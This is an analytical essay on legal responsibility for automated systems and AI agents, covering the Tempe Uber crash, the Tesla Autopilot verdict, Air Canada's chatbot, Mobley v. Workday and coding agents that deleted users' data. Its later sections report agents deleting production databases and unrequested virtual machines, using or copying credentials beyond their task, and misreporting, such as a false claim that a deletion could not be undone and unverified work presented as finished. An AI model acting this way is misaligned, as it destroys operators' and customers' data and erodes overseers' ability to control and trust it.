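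In a letter of 4 March 2019, eight months before the NTSB published these findings, the chief prosecutor of Yavapai County wrote that there was "no basis for criminal liability" for Uber (Polk, 2019). The case had gone to Yavapai to avoid a conflict of interest, because neighbouring Maricopa County, where Tempe lies, had worked with Uber before. The letter did not explain the decision, as Jones Day (2019) noted, so it is impossible to tell whether the obstacle was the law or the evidence. The prosecutor also recommended that the Tempe police investigate Vasquez further (Shepardson and Somerville, 2019).

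In September 2020, prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide, a felony with a minimum sentence of one year in prison, according to the television station KTNV. She had told police that Herzberg "came out of nowhere", and a dashboard video seemed to support her, since Herzberg becomes visible only about two seconds before the impact. But NTSB investigators who visited the site at night found it much better lit than the video suggested. In July 2023, Vasquez pleaded guilty to the lesser crime of endangerment, and Newsday (2023) reported that the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. Under the plea agreement, the conviction could become a misdemeanour if she completed probation.

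Uber settled with Herzberg's family and closed its Arizona testing programme (Fortune, 2019). Because Uber settled and Vasquez pleaded guilty, no jury compared their shares of the fault. The NTSB came closest to making that comparison, but federal law bars its report as evidence in lawsuits for damages.

### The moral crumple zone

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how people are blamed for accidents involving automated systems over which they had limited control. It draws on several well-known accidents and the press coverage that followed. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, according to a summary published by EPIC, an organisation that promotes ethnography, the human absorbs the moral and legal blame, which protects the technological system "at the expense of the nearest human operator". This can happen by accident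 or by design.

Elish challenges the assurance that a "human in the loop" can always overrule the machine. The University of Miami School of Law's *Madeleine Elish on 'Moral Crumple Zones'*, which introduces an earlier version of the paper, adds that in practice many parties share control. John Naughton wrote in an Observer column that Uber's safety driver was in the same position as the operators of the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the pilots of a crashed Air France plane.

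The outcome in Tempe fits the description well. Vasquez was the nearest human and the only party convicted of a crime, although Uber had designed both the software and her job.

It is harder to say whether the test driver had only limited control. She had a steering wheel and a brake pedal, and she would probably have avoided the crash or reduced its force if she had been watching the road, as her job required. Uber had given her at least three weeks of training, including practice with pedestrians who stepped into the road, and had told her not to use a phone. Arizona law also forbids watching video while driving. Someone who killed a person while doing so in an ordinary car could hardly blame the manufacturer. On this view, prosecutors were right to hold her responsible, whatever they should have done about Uber.

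The main reply comes from research on automation complacency, paying too little attention to an automated system, usually because it seldom fails. The NTSB cites evidence of it from air traffic control, aviation accidents and simulated industrial plants. People are worse at noticing failures when failures are rare, so a system can become harder to supervise as it improves. The NTSB described people as "very poor" at monitoring automation for failures. If that is right, Uber gave Vasquez a task it should have expected many people to do badly, then removed the colleague who might have kept her alert and rarely checked whether she was doing it.

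But complacency explains some lapses better than others. A driver whose attention drifts after an hour of empty road has not chosen to stop watching. Vasquez started streaming her show a few minutes before the car reached a public road, so boredom on that trip cannot explain why she put it on. Her 73 earlier trips might, if she had learned from them that she rarely had to intervene. The NTSB describes her behaviour as both deliberate distraction and a typical effect of complacency, which are compatible. Research on how people tend to behave makes the lapse more predictable, which counts against Uber, but it does not show that Vasquez could not have put the phone away.

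There is also evidence that she could respond to the system's alerts. About 19 minutes before the crash, an alert sounded that the system was about to switch off, and she took the wheel three seconds later. In the crash itself, the alert came 0.2 seconds before impact. *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, an article in the Arizona State Law Journal, asks whether it is reasonable to expect anyone to respond instantly. An attentive driver would not have needed to, because she would have seen Herzberg herself, but a driver who depended on the alert would not have had time to react.

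It was fair to blame Vasquez, though the research is a reason to blame her less. Elish's account fits the case best in describing how the blame went no further than her. Although she controlled what she looked at, Uber had decided how much would depend on it.

The wholesaler's review of her bookkeeping agent has the same weakness. If she catches 80% of the agent's failures while they are common, she will probably catch a smaller share once they are rare, so the benefit of her review falls faster than the failure rate. Planting errors in the accounts from time to time would measure her attention and might also help maintain it, because she would see failures more often.

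### Benavides v. Tesla

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in the Florida Keys with Autopilot on. Autopilot can steer the car and control its speed, but the driver has to keep watching the road. McGee bent down to pick up his phone, and the car ran a red light and a stop sign at about 62 miles per hour. It hit a parked SUV, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and seriously injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

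In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33% responsible and the driver 67%. According to *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡* (2026), a report on the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技 that drew on the car news site Electrek, the jury awarded about $43 million in compensation and another $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone. Because punitive damages are meant to punish and deter, a party with a third of the fault can still owe far more than a third of the victims' losses.

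Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida. It argues that McGee's recklessness caused the crash, not a defect in the car. Benavides's estate and Angulo replied in September 2026 that the jury had enough evidence to find that defects contributed to the crash and that McGee was misled about Autopilot's safety (Curley, 2026, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*).

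Tesla's share of the blame depends largely on why McGee took his eyes off the road. Drivers reach for dropped phones in ordinary cars too, and if he would have done the same without Autopilot, Tesla's marketing made no difference. If he did it because he believed the car would stop by itself, his recklessness was partly a result of what Tesla had led him to believe. A warning to stay attentive strengthens Tesla's case, since a driver who ignores one is more clearly at fault, but it helps less if the product's name and advertising suggest that the warning is a formality. In its report on the Tempe crash, the NTSB listed "Autopilot" among several carmakers' product names that can add to public confusion about how much a car can do by itself.

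The complacency research is also relevant to what Tesla should have expected. In 2017, after a crash near Williston, Florida, the NTSB asked six makers of such driver-assistance systems to better detect when drivers stop paying attention and to alert them. A manufacturer that had read that recommendation could not easily claim in 2019 that it hadn't expected a driver to be inattentive.

Business groups have backed Tesla. A manufacturers' association told the court that the verdict would punish carmakers for failing to prevent reckless driving (Kang, 2026, *Biz Group Urges 11th Circ. To Toss $243M Tesla Crash Verdict*). Groups led by the US Chamber of Commerce argued that the verdict could hold back innovation (Kang, *Tesla's $243M Crash Verdict Can't Stand, Biz Groups Say*). An association of plaintiffs' lawyers, which like the business groups has an interest in the outcome, answered that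 liability encourages companies to build safer products (Curley, *Plaintiffs Bar Says $243M Tesla Verdict Doesn't Hurt Innovation*).

The attorneys general of Florida, Georgia and Alabama also support Tesla. They asked the court to overturn the verdict or at least limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation, which they say Florida law requires. On the figures above, that would cut the punitive damages from $200 million to about $129 million. In November 2026, Tesla was still urging the court to vacate the verdict, as Curley reported in *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*.

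### Why the outcomes differed

| | Tempe, 2018 | Florida Keys, 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Person at the wheel | Vasquez, an employee testing the car | McGee, a driver using a product |
| Who decided when and where to use the system | Uber | McGee |
| Outcome for the person | Guilty plea, three years' probation | 67% of the fault |
| Outcome for the company | No charges; settlement with the family | 33% of the fault, about $243 million in damages, under appeal |

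Uber had more control over the conditions that led to its crash than Tesla had over those that led to McGee's. Uber chose the route, set Vasquez's hours, wrote the software, switched off Volvo's automatic emergency braking and had a camera pointed at her. Tesla designed and sold the car, but McGee decided to use Autopilot on that road. If responsibility followed control, Uber would bear more of it than Tesla, but of the two companies, only Tesla has had a jury find against it.

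The type of case explains much of the difference. A prosecutor has to decide separately whether each party committed a crime, and Vasquez's guilty plea settled only her own case. The Miami jury could divide fault between the driver and the company. Uber might well have done worse in a civil trial, because it employed Vasquez and could have been vicariously liable for her negligence. Tesla did not employ McGee, so the plaintiffs had to prove that the company itself had done something wrong. A legislature can decide in advance who answers for a self-driving car, as Britain's has, but Arizona had left the question to prosecutors and private settlements.

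Uber made its cars safer without a verdict against it. When it resumed testing in December 2018, it put two people in each car again, installed a camera system that sounded a chime when the driver looked away for several seconds, and let the software brake hard even when braking could only soften an impact. It also limited its tests to 25 miles per hour. Prosecutors had not yet cleared the company, and Arizona's governor had suspended its testing there, so Uber may have acted out of fear of liability, a wish to be allowed back on the road, or both. One case is not enough to tell. Uber made these changes after Herzberg's death, although it had used two-person crews and cameras before the crash.

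## Air Canada's chatbot and the law of electronic agents

In both crashes, a human at the wheel could take part of the blame. Air Canada had nobody in that position when a chatbot on its website misinformed a customer, and the airline argued that it could not be liable for what the chatbot had written.

### What the chatbot told Jake Moffatt

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. The same day, Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto and asked the chatbot about bereavement fares, the airline's reduced fares for people travelling because of a death in the family. The chatbot replied that customers who had already travelled could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The reply linked to a page where Air Canada stated that it did not accept applications after travel.

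Moffatt bought two one-way tickets, for C$794.98 and C$845.38, and applied for a partial refund within a week. An Air Canada representative later admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but the airline offered only a $200 coupon. Moffatt took the dispute to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal without a lawyer.

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, tribunal member Rivers (2024) treated the complaint as negligent misrepresentation. Moffatt had to show that Air Canada owed them a duty of care, that its statement was untrue or misleading, that it made the statement negligently, that they reasonably relied on it, and that they lost money as a result. Rivers found that Air Canada owed the duty because it was selling a service to a consumer, and that it had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. The airline could not explain why customers should trust the linked page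 over the chatbot, or why they should have to check one part of its website against another. Rivers also accepted that Moffatt would not have flown at short notice for the full fare.

Air Canada said it could not be liable for information from its "agents, servants, or representatives", including a chatbot, and gave no reason. Taken literally, that would have excused it for mistakes by its human staff too. Rivers wrote that the airline was in effect treating the chatbot as "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". The phrase is his, not the airline's. He called the argument remarkable and held that the chatbot was just part of the website, for which Air Canada was responsible. (California now bars defendants by statute from arguing that an AI caused the harm autonomously.)

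He ordered the airline to pay C$812.02, made up of $650.88 in damages, $36.14 in interest and $125 in fees. He seems to have added the two fares incorrectly, using $1,630.36 instead of $1,640.36, so Moffatt should have received $10 more.

The decision carries very little authority. *It Was My Chatbot, Not Me* (McKeen, 2024) explains that the tribunal hears small claims of up to $5,000. Its decisions do not bind the courts or even its own members in later cases. Rivers decided the case on written submissions, and an Air Canada employee represented the airline. Barry Sookman's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) calls the case a milestone, but also an incremental step from earlier law on companies' pre-programmed tools. Even that step may have been small, because Air Canada never explained how its chatbot worked, and the conversation took place before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

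Rivers also did not make companies liable for every error. An airline that could show it had tested its chatbot thoroughly might persuade another tribunal that it had taken reasonable care. Air Canada also tried to rely on its contract terms but failed to produce them.

### The agent as a tool

Rivers's view of the chatbot fits the older of two legal theories, which treats an AI agent as a tool and whatever it does as its operator's act. The American Law Institute, a body of judges, professors and practising lawyers, adopted this view in its Restatement (Third) of Agency (2006), an influential summary of American case law. According to its commentary, a computer program cannot be an agent in the legal sense. It is an instrument of the person using it, even if it malfunctions in a way that neither its designer nor its user expected. Even so, if a tool injures somebody, its user may be liable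 only for carelessness, and Moffatt too had to prove negligence.

The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model statute that nearly every American state has adopted, applies the same idea to contracts. It defines an "electronic agent" as a program or other automated means that a person uses to start an action or respond to messages without human review. Such programs can form a contract even if no person knew of their actions or read the terms. The drafters explained in their comments that the intention a contract requires comes from how people program and use the machine. They had in mind programs that follow preset rules, but foresaw that AI might produce more autonomous ones and left the courts to adapt the definition.

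Suppose the wholesaler asks an AI agent to find her a flight to a trade fair later that week. She expects a list of options, but the agent buys a $600 non-refundable ticket with the card saved in her browser. If the law treats the agent as a tool, the purchase is hers. The Act lets people undo some mistakes they make when dealing with another party's electronic agent, but only if that agent gave them no chance to prevent or correct the error, and airline websites normally provide that chance on a confirmation page. She could try to recover the $600 from the AI agent's vendor, though vendors' terms often exclude such losses.

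### The agent as something like an employee

An employer is liable for an employee's wrongs, such as careless driving, if the employee was acting within the scope of the job. A delivery driver who speeds to finish a round is usually within it, even if the employer has forbidden speeding, but one who borrows the van for a weekend away probably is not. For a contract such as the ticket, the test is whether the agent had authority to make it for the principal, the person the agent acts for.

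An agent has actual authority to do something if it reasonably believes, from the principal's words and conduct toward it, that she wants it to do so. A human assistant told to "find" a flight would not normally think this included paying for a non-refundable one. He might if the principal had used the same words before and been pleased when he booked. Whether a language model believes anything is disputed, so a court applying this test would probably ask what a reasonable assistant would have understood.

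Apparent authority protects the other party to the deal. The purchase binds the wholesaler if the airline reasonably believed that the agent had authority to buy for her and that belief came from something she said or did. The agent's own assurances are not enough, but giving it access to her airline account and card might be, since people often let assistants buy tickets that way. The doctrine fits less well if the airline thought it was dealing with the wholesaler herself. A court might still hold her to the purchase, because she gave the agent the means to make it look like her own.

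Ratification means adopting an unauthorised act afterwards. If the wholesaler reads the confirmation the next morning and takes the flight, she has ratified the purchase and must accept all of it, including the no-refund condition. Silence can also count as ratification if it reasonably suggests consent. A person generally has to know the important facts to ratify an act, so an operator who never reads the agent's log may not know enough to ratify anything. It would be harder for her to rely on not knowing if she had reason to check the details and accepted the purchase without looking.

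| Situation | Agent as a tool | Agent as something like an employee |
|---|---|---|
| The airline has no reason to doubt the purchase | She has bought the ticket | She has probably bought it, through apparent authority |
| She had told the airline that she approves every purchase herself | She has bought it, unless the law of mistake releases her | She has not bought it |
| She learns of the purchase and takes the flight | She had already bought it | She has bought it, by ratification |

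So the pictures differ most when the airline had some warning. If the purchase does not bind the wholesaler, the airline may lose the sale of a seat it had held for her. If a human assistant had claimed authority he lacked, the airline could have sued him for its loss, but it cannot sue a program. Treating an AI agent as an employee therefore leaves outsiders worse off than they would be with a real employee.

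The bookkeeping agent's login to the supplier's system raises a similar problem. The login was probably within the scope of the agent's job, because it was looking for an invoice the wholesaler needed. But the wholesaler still would not be vicariously liable, since a program commits no legal wrong. Treating the agent as a tool seems better for now, at least where outsiders are concerned. This can be harsh on an operator who followed the vendor's default settings, but she and the vendor can argue about that between themselves.

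### When the vendor is the agent

Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty who has anxiety and depression, says he applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday's screening software and was rejected every time. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. In February 2023 he sued Workday but none of the employers. The federal laws he relied on forbid employers to discriminate, and define "employer" to include "any agent" of one.

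In *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* (2024), the US District Court for the Northern District of California allowed part of the case to proceed on the theory that Workday acted as an agent of the employers that used its software. Judge Rita Lin held that Workday would be their agent if, as Mobley alleged, they had handed over to it the traditional job of rejecting candidates. It didn't matter that Workday used software to do this, because the statutes don't distinguish automated agents from human ones. She contrasted Workday with the maker of a spreadsheet program that an employer uses to sort applicants by birthdate and remove everyone over forty. The spreadsheet's maker is not the employer's agent, because its program takes no part in deciding whom to hire.

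Lin gave an example of the gap a different ruling would leave. A vendor might secretly build a tool that rejects graduates of historically Black colleges. The employers using it would not know, so they would not have discriminated intentionally. If the vendor were not their agent, apparently nobody would be liable for intentional discrimination.

Lin dismissed Mobley's own claims of intentional discrimination because he had not alleged facts showing Workday meant to discriminate. The surviving federal claims concern "disparate impact", where a practice puts a protected group at a disadvantage whether or not anyone intended it. At this stage a judge assumes the plaintiff's factual allegations are true, so she did not find that Workday had discriminated or even that it had made hiring decisions.

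The ruling treats Workday, a company that can be sued, as the agent, not its software, so it does not change the Restatement's view of computer programs. This also limits how far the ruling would help the wholesaler's supplier, whose claim over the login would not rest on a statute that covers "any agent" of an employer.

Lin saw reason to hold Workday liable partly because no one alleged that its customers controlled its tools tightly. This is in tension with the Restatement, which requires an agent to be subject to the principal's control. Chang (2026), in *Algorithm as Agent*, replies that the right to control is enough, however rarely the principal uses it. Employers can switch off features, audit the results, override a rejection or end the contract. This is a fair answer under the Restatement, though a right to override does little to help an applicant whose file no recruiter opens.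 Chang also points to Californian regulations of October 2025 that define an employer's agent in similar terms and expressly cover decisions made through automated systems.

In May 2025, Lin gave preliminary approval for applicants to join a collective claim for age discrimination. In June 2026, she let most of an expanded complaint go ahead. That decision was also not a final ruling on the merits, as Duane Morris' *The Class Action Weekly Wire* notes. In September, the plaintiffs asked for permission to bring a class action, which could cover millions of applicants.

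Workday opposed that request on 10 November 2026 and asked Lin to break up the age collective, which more than 15,000 people have joined. According to Infobae's *Demandan a Workday por presunta discriminación de su software de IA* (2026), Workday argues that each customer sets up the software differently and makes its own decisions, and that nobody has shown that its tools assessed most of the applications. Lin plans to hear the class question in March 2027 and has not yet ruled on the collective. The argument that customers make their own decisions could also hurt Mobley at trial, since the agency theory depends on Workday having taken part in those decisions. Workday told ITPro, in *‘The claims in the suit are false’*, that its tools "don't make hiring decisions in California or anywhere else".

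### The "operational agency" proposal

Mukherjee and Chang (2026) argue in *Operational Agency* that tort law expects either a tool under somebody's control or a person who can be sued, but an AI agent acts too independently to be a tool and has no legal status as a person. (This is Hannah Chang, not the Chang who wrote about Workday.) Idaho and Utah have ruled out legal personhood for AI by statute. Mukherjee and Chang would not grant it personhood either, but would let courts use an agent's behaviour as evidence about the people behind it.

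They propose looking at three features of a system: goal-directedness in place of intent, predictive processing in place of foresight, and safety architecture in place of the standard of care. In the flight example, a court might ask whether the agent kept working towards a booking after it found suitable flights, whether it had registered that the ticket was non-refundable, and whether the vendor required confirmation before payment. The court would then draw a graph of how the developer, vendor, operator and any other AI systems contributed, and use it to divide responsibility among the humans and companies.

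The graph is meant for harder cases than a dispute over a plane ticket. Mukherjee and Chang imagine a user who asks an agent for a report on market trends. The agent starts several other agents, which copy large amounts of copyrighted material. The user gave a lawful, general instruction, and the developer can say it sold a general-purpose tool, so each seems too remote from the copying to be liable.

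They also point to an old precedent for holding one party liable for another that had no legal personality. Under Roman law, a master who gave a slave a fund to manage was liable for the slave's related dealings only up to the value of the fund, unless he had ordered the transaction himself. A similar rule for AI would limit the wholesaler's liability to the $500 she had set aside in an account for her agent, but anyone who lost more would have to bear the rest.

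Operational agency is weakest where it infers a human's state of mind from the machine's behaviour. Mukherjee and Chang justify this inference on the grounds that an agent's behaviour comes from training that rewards human-like patterns of decision-making. That connects the agent's general tendencies to people's choices, but it does not show that anybody intended this purchase. If the developer could not have predicted the purchase, treating the agent's goal-directedness as a proxy for intent would attribute to someone an intention that nobody had. Safety architecture is a more convincing test, but a court can already ask in a negligence case whether a careful vendor would have required confirmation. The proposal therefore seems more useful for proving carelessness than intent. For example, if a vendor's own test logs showed agents buying tickets when told only to find them, the vendor would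 struggle to argue that the wholesaler's purchase was unforeseeable.

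## Coding agents that deleted their users' data

Programmers were among the first people to leave agents working alone, and some have suffered serious losses. A coding agent writes software, runs it and changes the files and databases that the software uses. Companies usually keep a live version that customers depend on, called production, and a separate copy for trying out changes, often called staging. A mistake in the copy does little harm, but in 2025 and 2026 several agents destroyed live data. The operator was usually the main victim, so the argument is mostly about whether the operator or the companies behind the agent should bear the loss.

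### Replit and Jason Lemkin's database

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, an events business and online community for software founders, spent several days building an application with Replit, whose agent writes and runs programs from instructions in ordinary English. He said he had told the agent not to change any code without his permission, according to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database* (2025). Nolan (2025), in *An AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software company’s database*, reported that the agent deleted a live database during a code freeze, a period when nobody is supposed to alter the software.

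The freeze existed only as text in the conversation. It may have made some actions less likely, but the agent still had access to the live database.

The agent wrote that it could not undo the deletion, and Lemkin seems to have believed it at first. The Stack, a technology news site, pointed out that Replit's documentation described a way to roll back to an earlier checkpoint, which would also reverse database changes. The software writer Jack Vanlightly recounts that Lemkin tried this and got his data back.

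Replit sold the agent and hosted the database, so it could hardly blame another company for the agent's access. Its chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised and said the deletion should never have been possible. Replit then began separating its customers' development databases from their live ones. Lemkin accepted that Replit was "a tool, with flaws like every tool", but asked how anyone could use it in production if it ignored instructions.

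Lemkin had some warning. Tom's Hardware reports that earlier in the trial he complained of "rogue changes, lies, code overwrites, and making up fake data". On the eighth day, the day before he discovered the deletion, he was still positive on balance, partly because he liked the agent's writing and its responses to his ideas. Neither was evidence that it would respect a freeze, and by then he had good reason to keep it away from data he needed. But Replit could separate the databases once, for all its customers, including those who use the service because they can't program.

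### PocketOS and the nine-second deletion

PocketOS sells software that car rental companies use to handle reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. On 24 April 2026, according to Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*, a coding agent was doing a routine task in the company's staging environment. The agent came from Cursor, which sells programming tools, and ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 model. Another company, Railway, hosted PocketOS's data.

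The agent found that some credentials did not match and tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume, a block of storage on Railway's servers. It used a token, in effect a password for programs, from a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created the token for managing web domains, but Railway's system also accepted it for deleting volumes and did not require confirmation. The deletion took nine seconds and erased the production database and the recent backups, which were both on the volume. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database”* reports that PocketOS had not realised the token allowed that kind of access.

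PocketOS's founder, Crane, blamed Cursor's agent, Railway's interface and the AI industry generally in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. Tom's Hardware's *Claude-powered AI coding agent deletes entire company database in 9 seconds* quotes his phrase "systemic failures". TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* puts more of the blame on PocketOS, for using the agent against live infrastructure instead of confining it to a test environment. These accounts conflict less than they seem to, because the agent's task concerned staging, but it could read a file containing a key to production, and what it could access depended on the credentials it could find.

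PocketOS eventually got its data back. According to ChatAI's *AI Coding Agent Deletes Startup's Entire Production Database in 9 Seconds* (2026), Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, helped restore it within an hour of joining the discussion of Crane's post. ChatAI gets the date of the deletion wrong, so its timings may be unreliable too. It also reports that the post was viewed 4.5 million times. A company with a smaller audience might have waited longer. Customers can start a rollback like Replit's themselves, so it doesn't depend on publicity.

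Railway was probably in the best position to prevent the loss. It could have limited each token to its purpose, required a person to confirm deletions, or kept the backups somewhere else. Any of these would also have protected its customers from careless employees and thieves. PocketOS could have kept the token out of the agent's reach. Cursor could have stopped its agent from running destructive commands without approval. Anthropic's share of the responsibility is harder to judge, because one deletion does not show how often Claude Opus 4.6 goes looking for credentials.

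### What an agent's confession proves

Both agents produced what looked like admissions of guilt. Lemkin asked, "So you deleted our entire database without permission during a code and action freeze?" The agent agreed, wrote that it had panicked, and called the deletion a "catastrophic failure on my part". Crane also asked his agent for an explanation, and used the word "confessed" in his title.

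A language model explains its actions the same way it produces any other text, by continuing the conversation so far. Lemkin's question already described the offence and everything that made it worse, so an apology was a likely reply whatever had caused the deletion. A person in that position might say they "panicked", but nothing in the exchange shows that a similar state in the model led to the command. The agent was also wrong about the rollback, which was much easier to get right than its own motives. When Lemkin had it write an apology email, he found lies or half-truths in that too.

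Some parts of a confession can still be useful. If the agent quotes a rule against destructive commands and the conversation log contains that rule, the model had the text available when it acted, so a missing instruction doesn't explain the deletion. But the confession could read much the same whether the rule failed because the model treated the deletion as a repair, because an instruction to finish the task had a stronger effect, or because the conversation had become very long.

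Engineers could learn more by restoring the conversation to the moment before the deletion and running it many times on a copy of the database, with the rule, without it and with different wording. If the agent deleted the database just as often without the rule, the rule had made no difference. Engineers could also put Lemkin's question to an agent that had deleted nothing. If that agent apologized too, they could learn little from the original apology.

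Reasoning that a model writes before it acts is better evidence than an explanation it writes afterwards, but it is also incomplete. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety report for a new family of models, reports that automated monitors for misbehaviour did substantially better when they had access to a model's reasoning than when they had only its actions and final answers. But when a tool failed, the reasoning of GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest of the models, sometimes included a plan to disclose the failure, and the model then presented unverified work as finished.

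### The warning about GPT-5.6 Sol

The system card also reports a test much like rerunning Lemkin's conversation. OpenAI took conversations in which its own staff had used coding agents, cut them off partway and had GPT-5.6 Sol and its predecessor, GPT-5.5, produce the next turn. Another model imitated the tools' responses, so the agents could not damage anything real. The imitation was fairly good. When OpenAI asked a model to pick the real conversation out of a pair, the model chose the simulated one 42% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

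An automated monitor graded each result from 0 to 4. Severity 3 covers behaviour that a reasonable user would probably not anticipate and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without approval or disabling a monitoring system. Sol reached severity 3 more often than GPT-5.5, and OpenAI saw a similar increase when it monitored real use inside the company. OpenAI described the absolute rates as low and never saw Sol reach severity 4, which covers actions that are part of a broader misaligned plan.

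In one real case, a user authorised Sol to delete three virtual machines, which are simulated computers running on a server. Sol could not find them where it looked, so it chose three others without asking, stopped the programs running on them and deleted working files. It later acknowledged that some unsaved work might be lost. In another case, when a job could not read its cloud files, Sol searched hidden stores of credentials and copied access tokens to another machine. The PocketOS agent, which ran on a rival company's model, had also responded to an access problem by using a credential that nobody had given it for the task.

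OpenAI attributed this behaviour to overeagerness and to the model's assumption that it may do anything the user has not clearly prohibited. The company suspected that Sol's greater persistence was part of the cause. The effects could be stronger when standing instructions told the model to keep going.

A separate test measured whether models overwrote a user's own changes and data, which OpenAI had deliberately placed in their way.

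| Model | Avoided overwriting | Avoided overwriting and completed the task |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.88 | 0.44 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.83 | 0.44 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra (smaller) | 0.81 | 0.37 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna (smallest) | 0.73 | 0.32 |

If these scores are shares of runs, Sol overwrote something in 17% of them and GPT-5.5 in 12%. In runs with no overwriting, Sol completed the task 53% of the time and GPT-5.5 did 50% of the time. So Sol seems to have been slightly more capable and slightly less careful. The test was designed to be hard, and overwriting should be much rarer in everyday use. OpenAI had given earlier models extra instructions to be cautious, but it trained the GPT-5.6 models to avoid overwriting without those instructions, partly so that they could work more autonomously.

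OpenAI published the card on 9 July 2026. It advised users to supervise the model's work as a coding agent, particularly on long tasks.

Within days, users reported deletions. Matt Shumer, who runs an AI company, wrote that Sol had deleted "almost ALL" of the files on his Mac. eWeek's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol Accused of Deleting Files, Production Data* describes his screenshot of the command, which erases files permanently instead of moving them to the Trash. Bruno Lemos, a developer, reported that Sol had deleted his entire production database. Another developer, Joey Kudish, lost some files but had backups.

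OpenAI investigated what it called a handful of reports that its coding agent, Codex, had deleted users' files. Thibault Sottiaux, who leads engineering on Codex, said this most often happened when users gave it full access to the computer without automatic review of its actions or a sandbox, which confines an agent to a limited area (quoted in Willison, 2026). The model would try to change $HOME, a setting that holds the location of the user's personal folder, to point to a temporary folder. It would then delete the personal folder by mistake.

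These reports do not give a failure rate, and The Indian Express cautioned in *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Sol users report missing files, deleted databases* that there was no statistically reliable evidence that the model was at fault. Complaints have continued with a later model, GPT-6 Sol. In *Told to reboot a server, it destroyed systemd*, a user called lasertiger claims that it caused more than $10,000 of damage after being told to restart a server, though nobody appears to have verified this.

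### Whether a published warning moves responsibility

The argument for holding the operator responsible is strongest in Shumer's case. He acknowledged using full-access mode, which let the agent run directly on his computer. OpenAI had warned that the model could occasionally delete important data, and Shumer could easily have limited the damage with a sandbox and a backup. Kudish's case shows how much backups help. Someone who runs an agent without either precaution after such a warning takes an avoidable risk.

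Lemos had made much the same argument. According to Mediafax's *OpenAI confirmă că GPT-5.6 a șters fișiere fără autorizare*, he had defended the model in an internal discussion and blamed the first case on the user's permissions. The same thing later happened to him. His experience doesn't refute the argument, but it suggests that people don't always act on a risk they know about.

Many users will not have known about the risk, because people who install a coding tool seldom read a long technical report about its model. The card opens with the six points that OpenAI considers most important. It mentions Sol's greater tendency to exceed the user's intent at the end of the first point, which is mainly about cybersecurity, and advises users to supervise the model much later. A warning shown when the user switches on full access would reach more of the people who need it, and would make it fairer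 to hold them responsible for heeding it.

The advice is also hard to follow. People pay less attention to automation that rarely fails, as the Tempe crash showed, and watching does little good when a single command can delete a folder before anyone reacts. The warning matched the failure only loosely. It mostly described a model that goes too far in pursuit of a user's goal, whereas the $HOME deletions look like a botched clean-up. The card does mention carelessness with destructive actions, but a user watching for overeagerness might not have paid much attention to a temporary folder.

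A warning is also evidence of what the developer knew. OpenAI had measured an increase in behaviour that users would strongly object to, so it could hardly call a destructive act unforeseeable. The American Law Institute holds, in its restatement of product liability law, that a warning is no substitute for a reasonably safe design. Courts have not settled when software counts as a product, but the principle makes sense here because a developer can build in a check against deleting a user's whole personal folder, so that each user doesn't have to remember to guard against it.

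OpenAI's response fits this view better than the idea that users who granted full access had accepted the risk. The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 is deleting user files when given full access* reports that the company says such deletions are extremely rare but should not happen even in unprotected mode. OpenAI promised extra safeguards and changed its documentation to steer users towards safer settings.

If publishing an unfavourable test result mainly helps people sue the developer, developers will publish fewer of them, and operators will know less about the risks. American courts generally don't let plaintiffs use later safety improvements to prove negligence, partly because companies might otherwise be afraid to make them. No such rule protects a warning published before the harm. Courts could reduce the problem by asking what a careful developer would have done about the risk, and by giving no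 credit to a developer that avoided looking for it.

The warning seems to make operators more responsible for how much access they grant, provided they saw it and had a safer option, but it is a much weaker excuse for a preventable fault in the agent. The user who named three virtual machines had set a clear limit, and it would be odd to say he accepted the loss of three others because a report had mentioned that the model might ignore such limits. A warning to the operator also doesn't reduce the rights of outsiders, such as customers whose records were in a deleted database.

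### Whether experienced users calibrate or grow complacent

Advice to supervise an agent is useful only if people keep supervising once they are used to it. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined this in Claude Code, the company's coding agent, using data from late 2025 and early 2026. It also covered 998,481 actions by agents that customers had built on Anthropic's models. To protect privacy, the researchers had a Claude model classify the underlying data instead of inspecting it themselves, and they checked the classifications against internal data where they could.

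By default, Claude Code asks the user to approve each action, but users can switch this off. People with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any approvals in roughly 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the figure was over 40%. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns (single stretches of work by the agent), compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions. The median turn lasts about 45 seconds. The longest one in a thousand grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026, then shortened somewhat.

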